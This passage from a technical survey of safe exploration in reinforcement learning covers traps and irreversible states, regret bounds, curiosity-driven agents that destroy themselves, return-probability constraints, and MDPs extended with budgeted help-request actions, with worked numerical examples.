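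The TUCRL algorithm limits how long an agent keeps trying to reach states it has never visited. Once the agent has tried an action in a given state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without reaching a never-visited state, it treats that transition as impossible. With 3,000 state-action pairs, the limit after three million steps is about 32 trials. Because the limit rises with $t$, the agent reconsiders from time to time and wastes steps trying to reach states it cannot reach. This becomes rare enough that regret still grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, with the diameter of the reachable part of the MDP in place of $D$.

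An agent that does not know which states are reachable cannot avoid this occasional waste. In another example from Fruit and colleagues, one action gives a safe reward of 1/2 per step. A second action gives no reward but has an unknown probability $q$ of reaching a better state, and if $q$ is above zero, the agent can eventually average 1 per step. After a thousand failures, the agent still cannot tell whether $q$ is zero or one in ten thousand. Fruit and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn reasonably fast for every positive $q$ and also keep its regret logarithmic when $q$ is zero.

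"Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes" describes TUCRL as able to explore efficiently in any finite MDP, but it assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL can handle places the mug can never get to, but the assumption fails if the mug can fall onto a floor from which the agent cannot retrieve it.

### Scoring the agent from the state it has reached

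Another way out is to score the agent only from the state it has reached. One such measure is $\gamma$-regret:

$$\text{Reg}_\gamma(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[(1-\gamma)\,V^{*}_\gamma(s_t) - r_t\right]$$

$V^{*}_\gamma(s_t)$ is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could earn from $s_t$, the agent's actual state. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns this total into an amount per step.

Suppose the agent picks the wrong action in the Heaven or Hell problem. At the first step, the best policy could have earned 1 per step and the agent earns 0, so its $\gamma$-regret rises by 1. From then on the agent is in Hell, where even the best policy earns 0, so its $\gamma$-regret stops growing. After $T$ steps, the agent's $\gamma$-regret is still 1, while its ordinary regret is $T$.

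Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, acknowledge that $\gamma$-regret may look like a weaker notion of regret, but point out that it allows sublinear bounds without any assumption about which states can reach which. They also show that in weakly communicating MDPs, a bound on $\gamma$-regret gives a bound on ordinary regret if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. So $\gamma$-regret is a good measure where the agent can undo its mistakes, but where it can't, low $\gamma$-regret is very little evidence that the agent did well.

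Jaksch and colleagues objected to this kind of measure for a reason that doesn't depend on traps. With $\gamma = 0$, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret, even if it never visits the states where the rewards are better.

Brafman and Tennenholtz lower the standard in a different way. They write that if one action in the starting state is right and the others lead somewhere bad, nobody can expect a learner without prior knowledge to guess correctly. They therefore compare R-MAX with what a policy can guarantee from the *worst* starting state. If the states include one where the mug is on the floor, that guarantee is zero for every policy, so R-MAX meets the standard even if the mug ends up there. They say their results are mainly of interest when the agent can get from any state to any other.

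### Agents that try everything

Judging an agent only from where it now stands is very lenient, so it is surprising that this standard can itself be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected discounted future reward of the agent's policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^{*}$ be the highest value possible after the same history $h_{<t}$ of actions, observations and rewards. The agent meets the standard if

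$$V^{*}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This covers far more than finite MDPs. Such agents exist, at least in theory: *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one named Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value doesn't approach the maximum of 1. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. This applies to the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point where its destruction is inaccessible to it.

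The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to carry out some plan, such as driving its arm into the table at full speed, but does so only nine times and then never again. A second environment could be identical to the real one until the tenth crash and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never crashes a tenth time, so its observations are the same in both. In the second environment, it passes up a value of 1 at every opportunity, while its own value stays below 1 by some margin. It therefore fails the standard there, contradicting the assumption that it meets the standard everywhere.

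So the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often if the opportunity keeps coming up. If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts and zero chance of surviving forever.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent fails a demanding standard, whereas here it meets an undemanding one and is wrecked as a result. This should worry us only to a limited extent, because the theorem gives no time scale and also allows for the event becoming inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, but it need not be bad. They note that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself.

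The standard is also an odd one to want, because it requires success even in worlds where a tenth crash brings an enormous reward. A sensible agent can decide that such worlds are too unlikely to explore. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but it bothered him that he could never find out.

Cohen and colleagues use a small calculation to show how an agent with prior odds can reach the same decision. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other has a prior probability of 1/2 of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and gets nothing, any later attempt has an expected value of at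 most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for not trying it again. The agent then stops trying, which frees it from having to try everything but gives up the guarantee, so it may miss out on a better reward forever.

### Sampling any state at will

Theorists can also let the learner sample from any state without travelling there. With a *generative model*, the learner names a state and an action and receives a random next state drawn with the true probabilities, as often as it likes and in any order. If the learner knows the reward in each state, one sample of each action then solves the Heaven or Hell problem, because sampling the action that leads to Hell doesn't trap the learner there.

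Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, work out how many samples are necessary when the learner fixes the number for each pair in advance. Their method is about as simple as it could be: take the same number of samples for every pair of state and action, treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and compute the best policy. For discounted reward, the total number of samples is of the order of

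$$\frac{SA\,\log(SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the final policy's value may fall short of the best. They prove that no method of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor. The diameter doesn't appear, and the result holds for every finite MDP, including those with traps.

The count leaves out what happens during the sampling. On a real robot, somebody would have to place the mug and the gripper in a chosen arrangement for each sample, and again after every fall, which is more work than an ordinary reset. A simulator can create these arrangements without that labor, but only if its designers already know how mugs slide and tip, which is much of what the robot was meant to find out.

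### Results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent results on average reward replace the diameter with $H$, the largest difference in total reward between two starting states under a best policy (Zurek and Chen add 1 to this difference). $H$ is never larger than the diameter, and it can be finite when the diameter isn't. If the mug comes in a box that it can leave but not re-enter, the diameter is infinite, but $H$ is small because starting in the box delays the agent by only a step or so. Using $H$ extends the guarantees from communicating to weakly communicating MDPs, but not to the floor example, where the difference in total reward grows for as long as the run lasts.

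The table also includes *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), which is about a learner that runs forever without resets. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, except the $\log T$ in its second row.

| Result | Guarantee | How it avoids the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zamir and colleagues, average reward | Regret of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ | Weakly communicating MDP |
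| *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* | Regret of order $\log T$, with the best possible constant for each MDP | Communicating MDP |
| Zamir and colleagues, $\gamma$-regret | Regret of order $\sqrt{SAT/(1-\gamma)}$ | Scores the agent from the state it has reached |
| Zurek and Chen, discounted reward | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples | Samples any state at will |
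| Zurek and Chen, average reward | $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ samples | Samples any state at will, in a weakly communicating MDP |

Progress within these assumptions has been quick. Zamir and colleagues note that the only earlier tractable algorithm with the optimal rate was guaranteed to reach that rate only after $H^{10}S^{40}A^{20}$ steps, which is about $10^{46}$ for ten states, two actions and $H = 1$. Their own algorithm instead adds a term of order $H^2S^3A$ to the regret, or about 2,000 in the same case. Like the earlier algorithm, it doesn't need to know $H$ in advance.

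Other recent papers make similar assumptions. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires a finite diameter. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) and *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) both require a weakly communicating MDP. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) describes the purpose of its assumption as "precluding the case of getting trapped in a bad state".

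Multichain MDPs, which can contain real traps, have received much less attention. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents the first analysis of policy gradient methods for them. These methods improve a policy by small adjustments, and the central theorem gives the effect of an adjustment on the average reward. This helps with optimising a policy, but a learner with a single start can't use it to find out what an untried action will do.

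The Heaven or Hell argument doesn't rule out an agent learning about an action without trying it. Some researchers assume that the agent starts out knowing which actions are catastrophic, or that it has a policy known to be safe. Others let it ask for help. Plaut and colleagues, whose own algorithm consults a mentor, know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to get regret guarantees for reward in multichain MDPs, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, both from 2019.

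## How far can an agent get without calling for help?

An agent can sometimes tell that an action is dangerous without trying it. A rover can detect from camera images that a slope is too steep to climb back up, and a robot that has pushed a mug around the middle of a table can partly predict how the mug will slide near the edge. Several methods use such evidence to keep an agent out of irreversible states.

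### Safety as the chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel represent what the agent knows by a *belief*, written $\beta$, which is a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. The belief is ergodic if, for every pair of states, a single policy is certain to get from one to the other, whichever of these MDPs is the real one. In place of certainty, the user chooses a safety level $\delta$ between 0 and 1. (In the regret bounds above, $\delta$ was a probability of failure. Here a high $\delta$ means more caution.)

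Suppose the agent leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. The policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\Pr(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ to } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \;\ge\; \delta.$$

The probability accounts for randomness in the outcome of each move and in the timing of the recall, and $\mathbb{E}_\beta$ averages over the MDPs in the belief. The recall occurs with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so with $\gamma = 0.999$ it comes after about 1,000 steps on average. For a helicopter learning to fly, $T$ might be the moment when fuel runs low, and $\delta$ the required probability of a safe landing.

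Moldovan and Abbeel reject the simpler approach of forbidding a list of dangerous states and actions. In their example, two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state, yet one is safe at level 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap. Something similar can happen with the mug. Suppose each push near the edge has a 10% chance of sending it to the floor. A policy that pushes twice and then stops leaves the mug on the table with probability 0.81, so it is safe at level 0.8. If the policy pushes at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the mug is still on the table at the recall only about 9% of the time. The push can't be labeled safe or dangerous on its own, because safety depends on how often the agent takes the risk, which only the whole policy determines.

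The other two counterexamples concern the belief. A robot goes through a door that locks behind it and faces two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, but it doesn't know which is which. Each possible world has a policy that leads home, but whichever exit the robot picks, its chance of getting home is one half. This is why the definition requires one return policy for the whole belief.

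The agent also can't average the possible transition probabilities and plan with the result. Suppose a robot arm either can or can't reach a mug on the floor, with equal odds. In the averaged model, each attempt to pick it up succeeds independently with probability one half, so an arm that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too, so the probability of ever picking up the mug is one half.

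### Why the exact problem is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding $\delta$-safe policies is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof turns 3SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about getting home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$U_1$ is true, or $U_2$ is false, or $U_3$ is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

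In the proof, the agent steps from its home to another state, and the only way back goes through the clauses one after another. Each clause has three states, one for each alternative, and the agent can move on from a state only if that alternative is true. The agent considers every combination of true and false values for the variables equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when all the clauses can be true at once. Fifty variables have about $10^{15}$ combinations, and no known method of checking whether one of them works is fast in every case.

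An agent that stays at home is always safe, even in this construction. The proof shows that it is hard to check whether a policy that leaves home is safe.

### A stricter condition that a computer can check

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore replace the exact condition with a stricter one. It does use the averaged transition probabilities, written $\bar p$, but adds a penalty for every uncertain move:

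$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar p(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

$P$ stands for the transition probabilities in an MDP drawn from the belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows the odds of the move, and negative otherwise. If a move either always works or never does, and the probability that it works is $q$ under the belief, the penalty is $-2q(1-q)$. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that a return probability calculated from the averages and these penalties never exceeds the true one under the belief.

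For the mug on the floor, $q$ is 0.5 and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.5. The calculated value $v$ of trying to recover it satisfies $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,v$, so $v = 0$. The true probability of recovery is 0.5, and plain averaging gave 1. With $q = 0.8$ the calculated value is 0.6, which puts the chance of failure at 40%, double the true 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in a small grid world. The agent therefore rejects some moves that are safe enough, but it never accepts one that the exact condition would forbid.

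The agent then solves two planning problems.

1. **The return.** It finds the best return policy in the averaged MDP, with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalties along the way. The resulting value $v(s)$ is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from $s$.
2. **The exploration.** It finds the policy that collects the largest bonus for visiting unfamiliar places, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big((1-\gamma)\,v(S_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(S_t, A_t)\big)\right] \ge \delta.$$

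The first term weights the return value of each state by the chance that the agent is there when the recall comes. The second adds the penalties for uncertain moves on the way out. The agent takes one step, updates its belief with what it observes, and solves both problems again. Any exploration method that uses bonuses fits this scheme, including R-MAX, the optimistic algorithm described earlier.

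### The Mars rover

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares, with heights taken from satellite images. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could not get out of a crater once it had driven in. It could measure heights at a distance, though less accurately the further away they were. Its score was how much it reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain, in 15,000 steps.

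| Safety level | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much, because it could keep moving. A constraint at level 0.98 based on plain averages did as badly as no constraint, so the difference between averaging and proper caution also matters in practice. At level 1.0, the rover couldn't explore.

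A safety level of 0.70 sounds reckless for a rover, and it doesn't guarantee even that much safety over a whole mission. The algorithm replans at every step and treats the current state as home, so each plan gets a new allowance of risk. Fifty plans that each used a full 2% allowance would leave only a 36% chance of avoiding trouble, though most steps over familiar ground use far less.

### Judging a state by its neighbours

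*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) reduces the amount of planning by separating where a move leads from whether it is safe. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the agent knows exactly where each move leads but has to learn whether it is safe. Every state has an unknown safety score, which changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the agent must never enter a state whose score is below a threshold $h$.

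The agent takes noisy measurements and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth function from samples and gives a margin of error at each point. This provides a lower bound $l(s')$ on the score of each state $s'$ already in the safe set. A new state $s$ at distance $d(s,s')$ passes the safety test if, for some such $s'$,

$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h.$$

If the threshold is 0, the lower bound at one spot is 0.6 and $L$ is 0.2 per metre, then everything within 3 metres of that spot passes, including places the agent has never visited. Before it enters a new state, the agent also checks that it can get there and back through states that pass. It heads for the most uncertain state that meets both conditions and whose measurement could enlarge the safe set.

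Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. They call the task "hopeless" unless the agent starts from a set of states it already knows to be safe.

In a test on a smaller area of the same Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable part and stayed out of the crater. Without the check for a way back, the rover quickly reached a state it couldn't safely leave, and without the safety threshold it drove over the crater's edge. These runs used a narrower margin of error than the theorem requires, so they are evidence that the method works in practice but don't test the guarantee.

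SafeMDP also assumes that every move ends exactly where the agent intended, but a rover on sand can slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to moves with random outcomes. Its method keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of making progress towards home and no chance of leaving the states that pass the safety test. It then removes states from which a slip could land outside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any state that is left, the agent can always try again after a failed attempt, so it gets home with probability 1.

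In one simulation, a robot moved in the intended direction 35% of the time and otherwise drifted diagonally. It reached its goal in all 80 trials without entering an unsafe state. An earlier method that does not account for the drift succeeded in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%.

Guaranteeing a way back takes a lot of computation when positions are continuous, so the continuous version drops that guarantee. In 425 runs, its standard form reached the goal 70% of the time and broke the safety limit 7% of the time. The remaining 23% of runs did neither, and Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can get stuck. They also applied this version to a tabletop task in which an arm had to push past identical-looking containers with different weights and balance, without tipping any too far. With one setting for the assumed randomness, the arm succeeded in 82% of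 simulated trials and tipped something too far in 4%. An otherwise similar method that did not account for the randomness succeeded in 36% and tipped something too far in 51%. A real arm then did the same task with Pringles cans filled to different degrees with rocks and packing foam.

With Gaussian processes, computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) instead use a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however many there are. Their method took 0.79 seconds of computing time to explore a simulated patch of Mars, and the rover broke no safety limits. A method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and broke one. The paper also reports that the new method certified 1,979 states as safe, against 674 for the other, but this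 comparison is hard to trust because the paper describes the grid as 40 by 40, which makes only 1,600 states.

### Starting with a safe policy or a model

An agent has less to infer if it already has a cautious policy to fall back on. The algorithm in Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with one, which might come from a simulator or old data. Harm counts as a cost, and the user sets a limit $d$ on the expected total for each episode. At every step, the agent adds the cost so far, $c_{<t}$, to a pessimistic estimate $Q$ of what will follow if it takes the exploratory action now and the cautious policy takes over afterwards. It goes ahead only if

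$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

and otherwise lets the cautious policy choose the action. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent keeps within the limit in every episode while its policy approaches the best one that does so. This allows it to visit places that the cautious policy would avoid. But each episode ends with a reset, so the agent never has to find its own way back to the start.

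In *Back to Base*, Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues (2025) require a robot to return to a chosen area by a deadline. They use the equations of motion to calculate whether it can still get there in time, despite any disturbances within set limits. A filter then changes the learner's actions as little as possible to keep that possible. They used this method to train a cart to swing up and balance a pole, with the filter returning the system to a safe starting state at the end of each episode. The same idea could bring a drone back to its dock before its battery runs out. However, the method needs equations of motion, and a learning agent is most useful when nobody has good ones.

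### Learning to undo

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method that needs no such model. The agent learns two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other tries to return the environment to a starting state, with a reward for getting close to one. As the agent practises returning, it learns to estimate how well a return would go after each action. If the reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, this value, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, estimates the probability of success. It serves the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's $v(s)$, but the agent learns it from experience instead of calculating it from a belief.

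Before taking an action for the task, the agent checks whether $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ is above a threshold. If not, it drops the action and the return policy takes over. At first the agent can return only from nearby states, so it stays close to the start. It goes further as its return policy improves.

A return policy also gives the agent more practice. In one simulated task, a robot had to swing a ball into a cup. An agent that trained without resets or a return policy never learned to catch the ball from below the cup, because once the ball was in the cup, the agent kept it there. Leave No Trace took the ball out again and learned the task. In another task, a running robot could fall off a cliff. Leave No Trace needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary episodic training and ended with a better policy. When a robot arm had to push a puck that it could knock out of reach, Leave No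 Trace achieved the same final reward with half the resets.

The weak point is the estimate for states that the agent has never seen. Eysenbach and colleagues train 20 neural networks to make this estimate and, in most of their experiments, stop the action if any one of them gives a value below the threshold. With only one network, the agent failed to learn the puck task and still needed many resets. More networks help, but they acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has needed a reset from that state or a similar one.

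### What the agent has to know first

In all these methods, the agent either learns about danger from something other than the fatal mistake or relies on a person to repair its first few mistakes.

| Method | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A belief that links what the agent can observe to what it hasn't yet tried |
| Turchetta and colleagues; Murali and colleagues | Known results of every move, a safe start, and a limit on how quickly safety changes from place to place |
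| Shinde and colleagues | The same, but with known odds for each move instead of known results |
| Wendl and colleagues | A policy that is already safe, limits on how abruptly the environment can behave, and a reset after every episode |
| Begzadić and colleagues | A model of the motion and limits on the disturbances |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | A way to recognise the starting states, and resets after early mistakes |

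In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has none of this. An agent that follows Moldovan and Abbeel's rule with a high safety level would refuse both actions and stay where it is, if it had that option. It would refuse even if it knew which action led to Heaven, because it couldn't get home from there.

None of these methods can help once the mug is on the floor. Wu and colleagues trained a large pretrained robot model with a reset every 2,560 steps, then added a script that checked the scene between tasks and triggered an extra reset if an object had fallen off the table or out of reach. The success rate rose from 14% to 64%. Replacing the script with a version of Leave No Trace's learned return worked no better than the regular resets alone, partly because the robot could still push objects out of reach while it was learning to put them back. The script also did best when every method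 was given 1,000 resets.

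## How does adding help actions and a budget to the decision process work?

Once the mug is on the floor, only somebody outside the robot's MDP can put it back. An appendix to the 2021 paper by Sharma and colleagues adds that person to the model by giving the agent extra actions that request help. Each request uses up part of a fixed budget. The appendix covers this in only one paragraph, so readers have to infer several details.

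### States, actions and costs

The construction starts from an ordinary MDP. In this section, $S$ and $A$ again stand for the sets of states and actions, not their sizes. The construction changes the MDP as follows.

1. The state becomes a pair $(s,h)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $h$ is the remaining intervention budget. The budget starts at $h_{\max}$.
2. The action set becomes $A \cup A_h$, where $A_h$ contains the help actions.
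3. A help action $a$ costs $c(s,a)$ and moves the pair from $(s,h)$ to $(s',\, h - c(s,a))$.
4. If $h - c(s,a) \le 0$, the environment moves instead to an absorbing state $s_\varnothing$, which it never leaves, and training ends.

Ordinary actions presumably work as before and cost nothing, which gives these transitions:

$$(s,h) \;\to\; \begin{cases} (s',\,h), \quad s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \in A, \\ (s',\,h-c(s,a)) & \text{if } a \in A_h \text{ and } h > c(s,a), \\ s_\varnothing & \text{if } a \in A_h \text{ and } h \le c(s,a). \end{cases}$$

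The paper gives the new set of states as a union, $S \cup \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$. Taken literally, this would make each state either an arrangement of the table or a number. But the rest of the paper's paragraph uses pairs, so the set must be the product $S \times \mathbb{R}_{\ge 0}$, with $s_\varnothing$ added. A union is correct for the actions, because every action is either an ordinary one or a request.

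$A_h$ can contain more than one kind of request. The robot might ask a person to pick up the mug or to reset the whole table, and $s'$ depends on which it chooses. The cost can also depend on the state, since a mug under a cupboard takes longer to fetch than one in the corner of the table. The budget can therefore limit the minutes of a person's time rather than the number of requests.

The appendix doesn't specify the reward for a help action. The original reward function covers only the actions in $A$, so a designer has to extend it. Zero is a natural choice, because the robot does no work while somebody fetches the mug. A negative reward would penalize the use of help, which the budget already limits.

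Sharma and colleagues offer no algorithm, theorem or experiment for this construction. They say they want to show that their framework is "general enough to include cases where a human is asked for help", which requires only a definition. Xie and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, later kept the help action but dropped the budget. Their agent can request any number of resets, and they evaluate a learning algorithm by how well its policy performs as a function of the number of interventions.

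### The last unit of budget

Suppose every reset costs 1 and the budget starts at 3. The first reset leaves 2 and the second leaves 1. A third would leave 0, so it ends the training instead. A budget of 3 therefore allows two resets, while a budget of 1 allows none and a budget of 3.01 allows three. In general, if all resets have the same cost $c$, the number of usable resets is $h_{\max}/c$, rounded up to a whole number, minus 1.

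The researchers may not have intended this. They write that the rule applies when the cost "exceeds the remaining budget", which would allow the third reset, but their formula, $h - c(s,a) \le 0$, rules it out. They also let $h$ be zero, although under the formula a budget that starts above zero can never be exactly zero while training continues. In a related paper, *Timing is Everything* (2022), the agent can spend its whole budget, because it may take up to $n$ costly actions and the penalty applies only when the counter drops below zero. The calculations below follow the formula, since it is more precise than the wording, and count only *usable* resets. A designer who prefers the other reading can add one unit to the budget.

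A more important rule is that the whole run ends if the agent makes a request that exceeds its remaining budget, although the environment could have refused the request instead. With the mug on the floor, the agent loses nothing when the run ends, because it would have earned no reward anyway. With the mug on the table, the request can be a serious mistake. Suppose an agent explores by taking a random action 10% of the time, choosing equally among two ordinary actions and one help action. It then calls for help by accident once every 30 steps on average. With a budget of 3, where each call uses one unit, these calls alone would end training after about 90 steps.

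One remedy is to remove any action that would exceed the remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) does this with a budget added to the state, for the related purpose of learning from recorded data under a limit on total cost. It also divides the remaining budget by the discount factor at each step, because the limit applies to discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unspent unit grows to about 2.9 units after ten steps. Sharma and colleagues don't discount the cost of help, which seems right if the budget stands for a person's time, because fetching a mug takes as long next week as it does today.

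### Help that the agent did not request

In the same construction, the environment can also force an intervention. In Sharma and colleagues' example, the agent enters an irreversible state that the environment can detect, and the environment then signals a person to bring the agent back. The transition is similar to the one for a requested intervention, so the cost comes out of the same budget and can end the training.

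Forced interventions need a detector, such as a sensor under the edge of the table to detect a falling mug. Wu and colleagues used a forced intervention of this kind, a script that reset the scene when an object had fallen or moved out of reach, but they did not include a budget in the state. Without a detector, either a person has to watch the robot or the agent has to notice that it is stuck. Xie and colleagues give the need for constant monitoring as their reason for wanting agents that ask for help.

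An agent that decides whether to request help can also decline help that isn't worth the budget it would use. Suppose a robot has dropped a part onto a shelf, where it can still do rough work on it for a reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 5 in total. Back at its bench, the robot could earn 1 per step, or 10 in total. A reset takes one step and uses one unit of budget. If the robot has two units left, the reset is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the robot should request it. If it has only one unit left, the reset ends the training, and the robot loses the 5 it could still have earned. An environment that forces a reset after every fall would cause the same loss, unless its designer accounted for the budget.

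### A part on a bench

A small example shows how the budget affects behaviour. A robot works on a part at a bench and knows exactly what its actions do. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the part on the bench. The fast action gives a reward of 2, but with probability 0.2 the part falls to the floor. No action earns a reward while the part is on the floor. The robot can't reach it there, but it can ask for a reset, which takes one step, gives no reward and returns the part to the bench. The discount factor is 0.9.

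Let $V_k$ be the most that the robot can earn in expectation, starting at the bench with $k$ usable resets, and let $F_k$ be the same for the floor. With no usable resets, the floor is worth nothing, so $F_0 = 0$. With at least one, the robot should call immediately, because waiting only delays its later rewards. The call takes one step and uses one reset:

$$F_k = 0.9\,V_{k-1}.$$

Always choosing the safe action earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 10$. If the robot instead chooses the fast action whenever it is at the bench with $k$ resets, it gets 2 now. After that it is still at the bench with probability 0.8 and on the floor with probability 0.2:

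$$V_k = 2 + 0.9\,(0.8\,V_k + 0.2\,F_k).$$

With no resets, this gives $2/0.28$, or about 7.14, so the robot should play safe and $V_0 = 10$. For $k \ge 1$, substituting $F_k = 0.9\,V_{k-1}$ and solving for $V_k$ gives

$$V_k = \frac{2 + 0.162\,V_{k-1}}{0.28}.$$

With one usable reset, the value is $(2 + 1.62)/0.28$, or about 12.93, which is more than the robot could earn by playing safe. Each further value is calculated from the previous one.

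| Budget at unit cost | Usable resets | Value of the fast action | Best action | Best value | Gain from the extra reset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 7.14 | Safe | 10 | |
| 2 | 1 | 12.93 | Fast | 12.93 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.62 | Fast | 14.62 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 15.60 | Fast | 15.60 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 16.95 | Fast | 16.95 | |

The last row comes from setting $V_k$ and $V_{k-1}$ equal, which gives $V = 2/0.118$. The robot gets more than 40% of the possible gain from the first reset and about 80% from the first three.

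Each reset after the first adds about 58% as much as the one before it ($0.162/0.28$). The decline comes entirely from discounting, because the robot uses each additional reset later. A reset lets the robot do one more round of fast work before it has to switch to safe work. On average, a round consists of five fast steps, which earn 10, and one idle step during the reset. Six steps of safe work would earn 6, so without discounting every reset would be worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first reset adds 3.86 and each later one adds only about 6% less than the one before it.

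The best choice also depends on how quickly the person responds. For a robot with a usable reset, working fast is still slightly better than working safely if the person takes seven steps to return the part, but at eight steps the robot should work safely, however many resets it has. Sharma and colleagues treat an intervention as a single transition, so a designer who expects slow responses has to include the delay in the states or the rewards.

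### Why the budget has to be part of the state

A camera on the bench would show the same picture whether the robot had three resets left or none. The best action is fast with three resets left and safe with none, so no rule based on the picture alone can choose the best action in both cases.

With one usable reset, a robot that always plays safe earns 10, and one that always works fast earns 11.28. A robot that chooses between the two at random each time earns at most 11.30, by working fast about 74% of the time. A robot that takes its budget into account earns 12.93 by working fast until it has used the reset and playing safe after that.

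The budget $h$ also belongs in the state because the process would not be Markov without it. If the state were only the part's position, calling for help when the part is on the floor would sometimes return the part and sometimes end the run, depending on how many calls the robot had already made.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, prove a similar point for budgets of damage. In their example, an agent must never do more than $\Delta$ units of damage. It can repeatedly go left, which earns reward but does one unit of damage each time, or go right, which ends the run. The best plan is to go left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy that ignores past damage can be sure of respecting the limit only if it always goes right, which earns the least. They therefore add the remaining budget to the state, making the new state set $S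 \times \{\Delta, \Delta-1, \ldots, 0\}$. They prove that, in problems where every run eventually ends, a policy needs to know only the current state and the remaining budget. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) also gives a small example where the best action in one state depends on the remaining budget.

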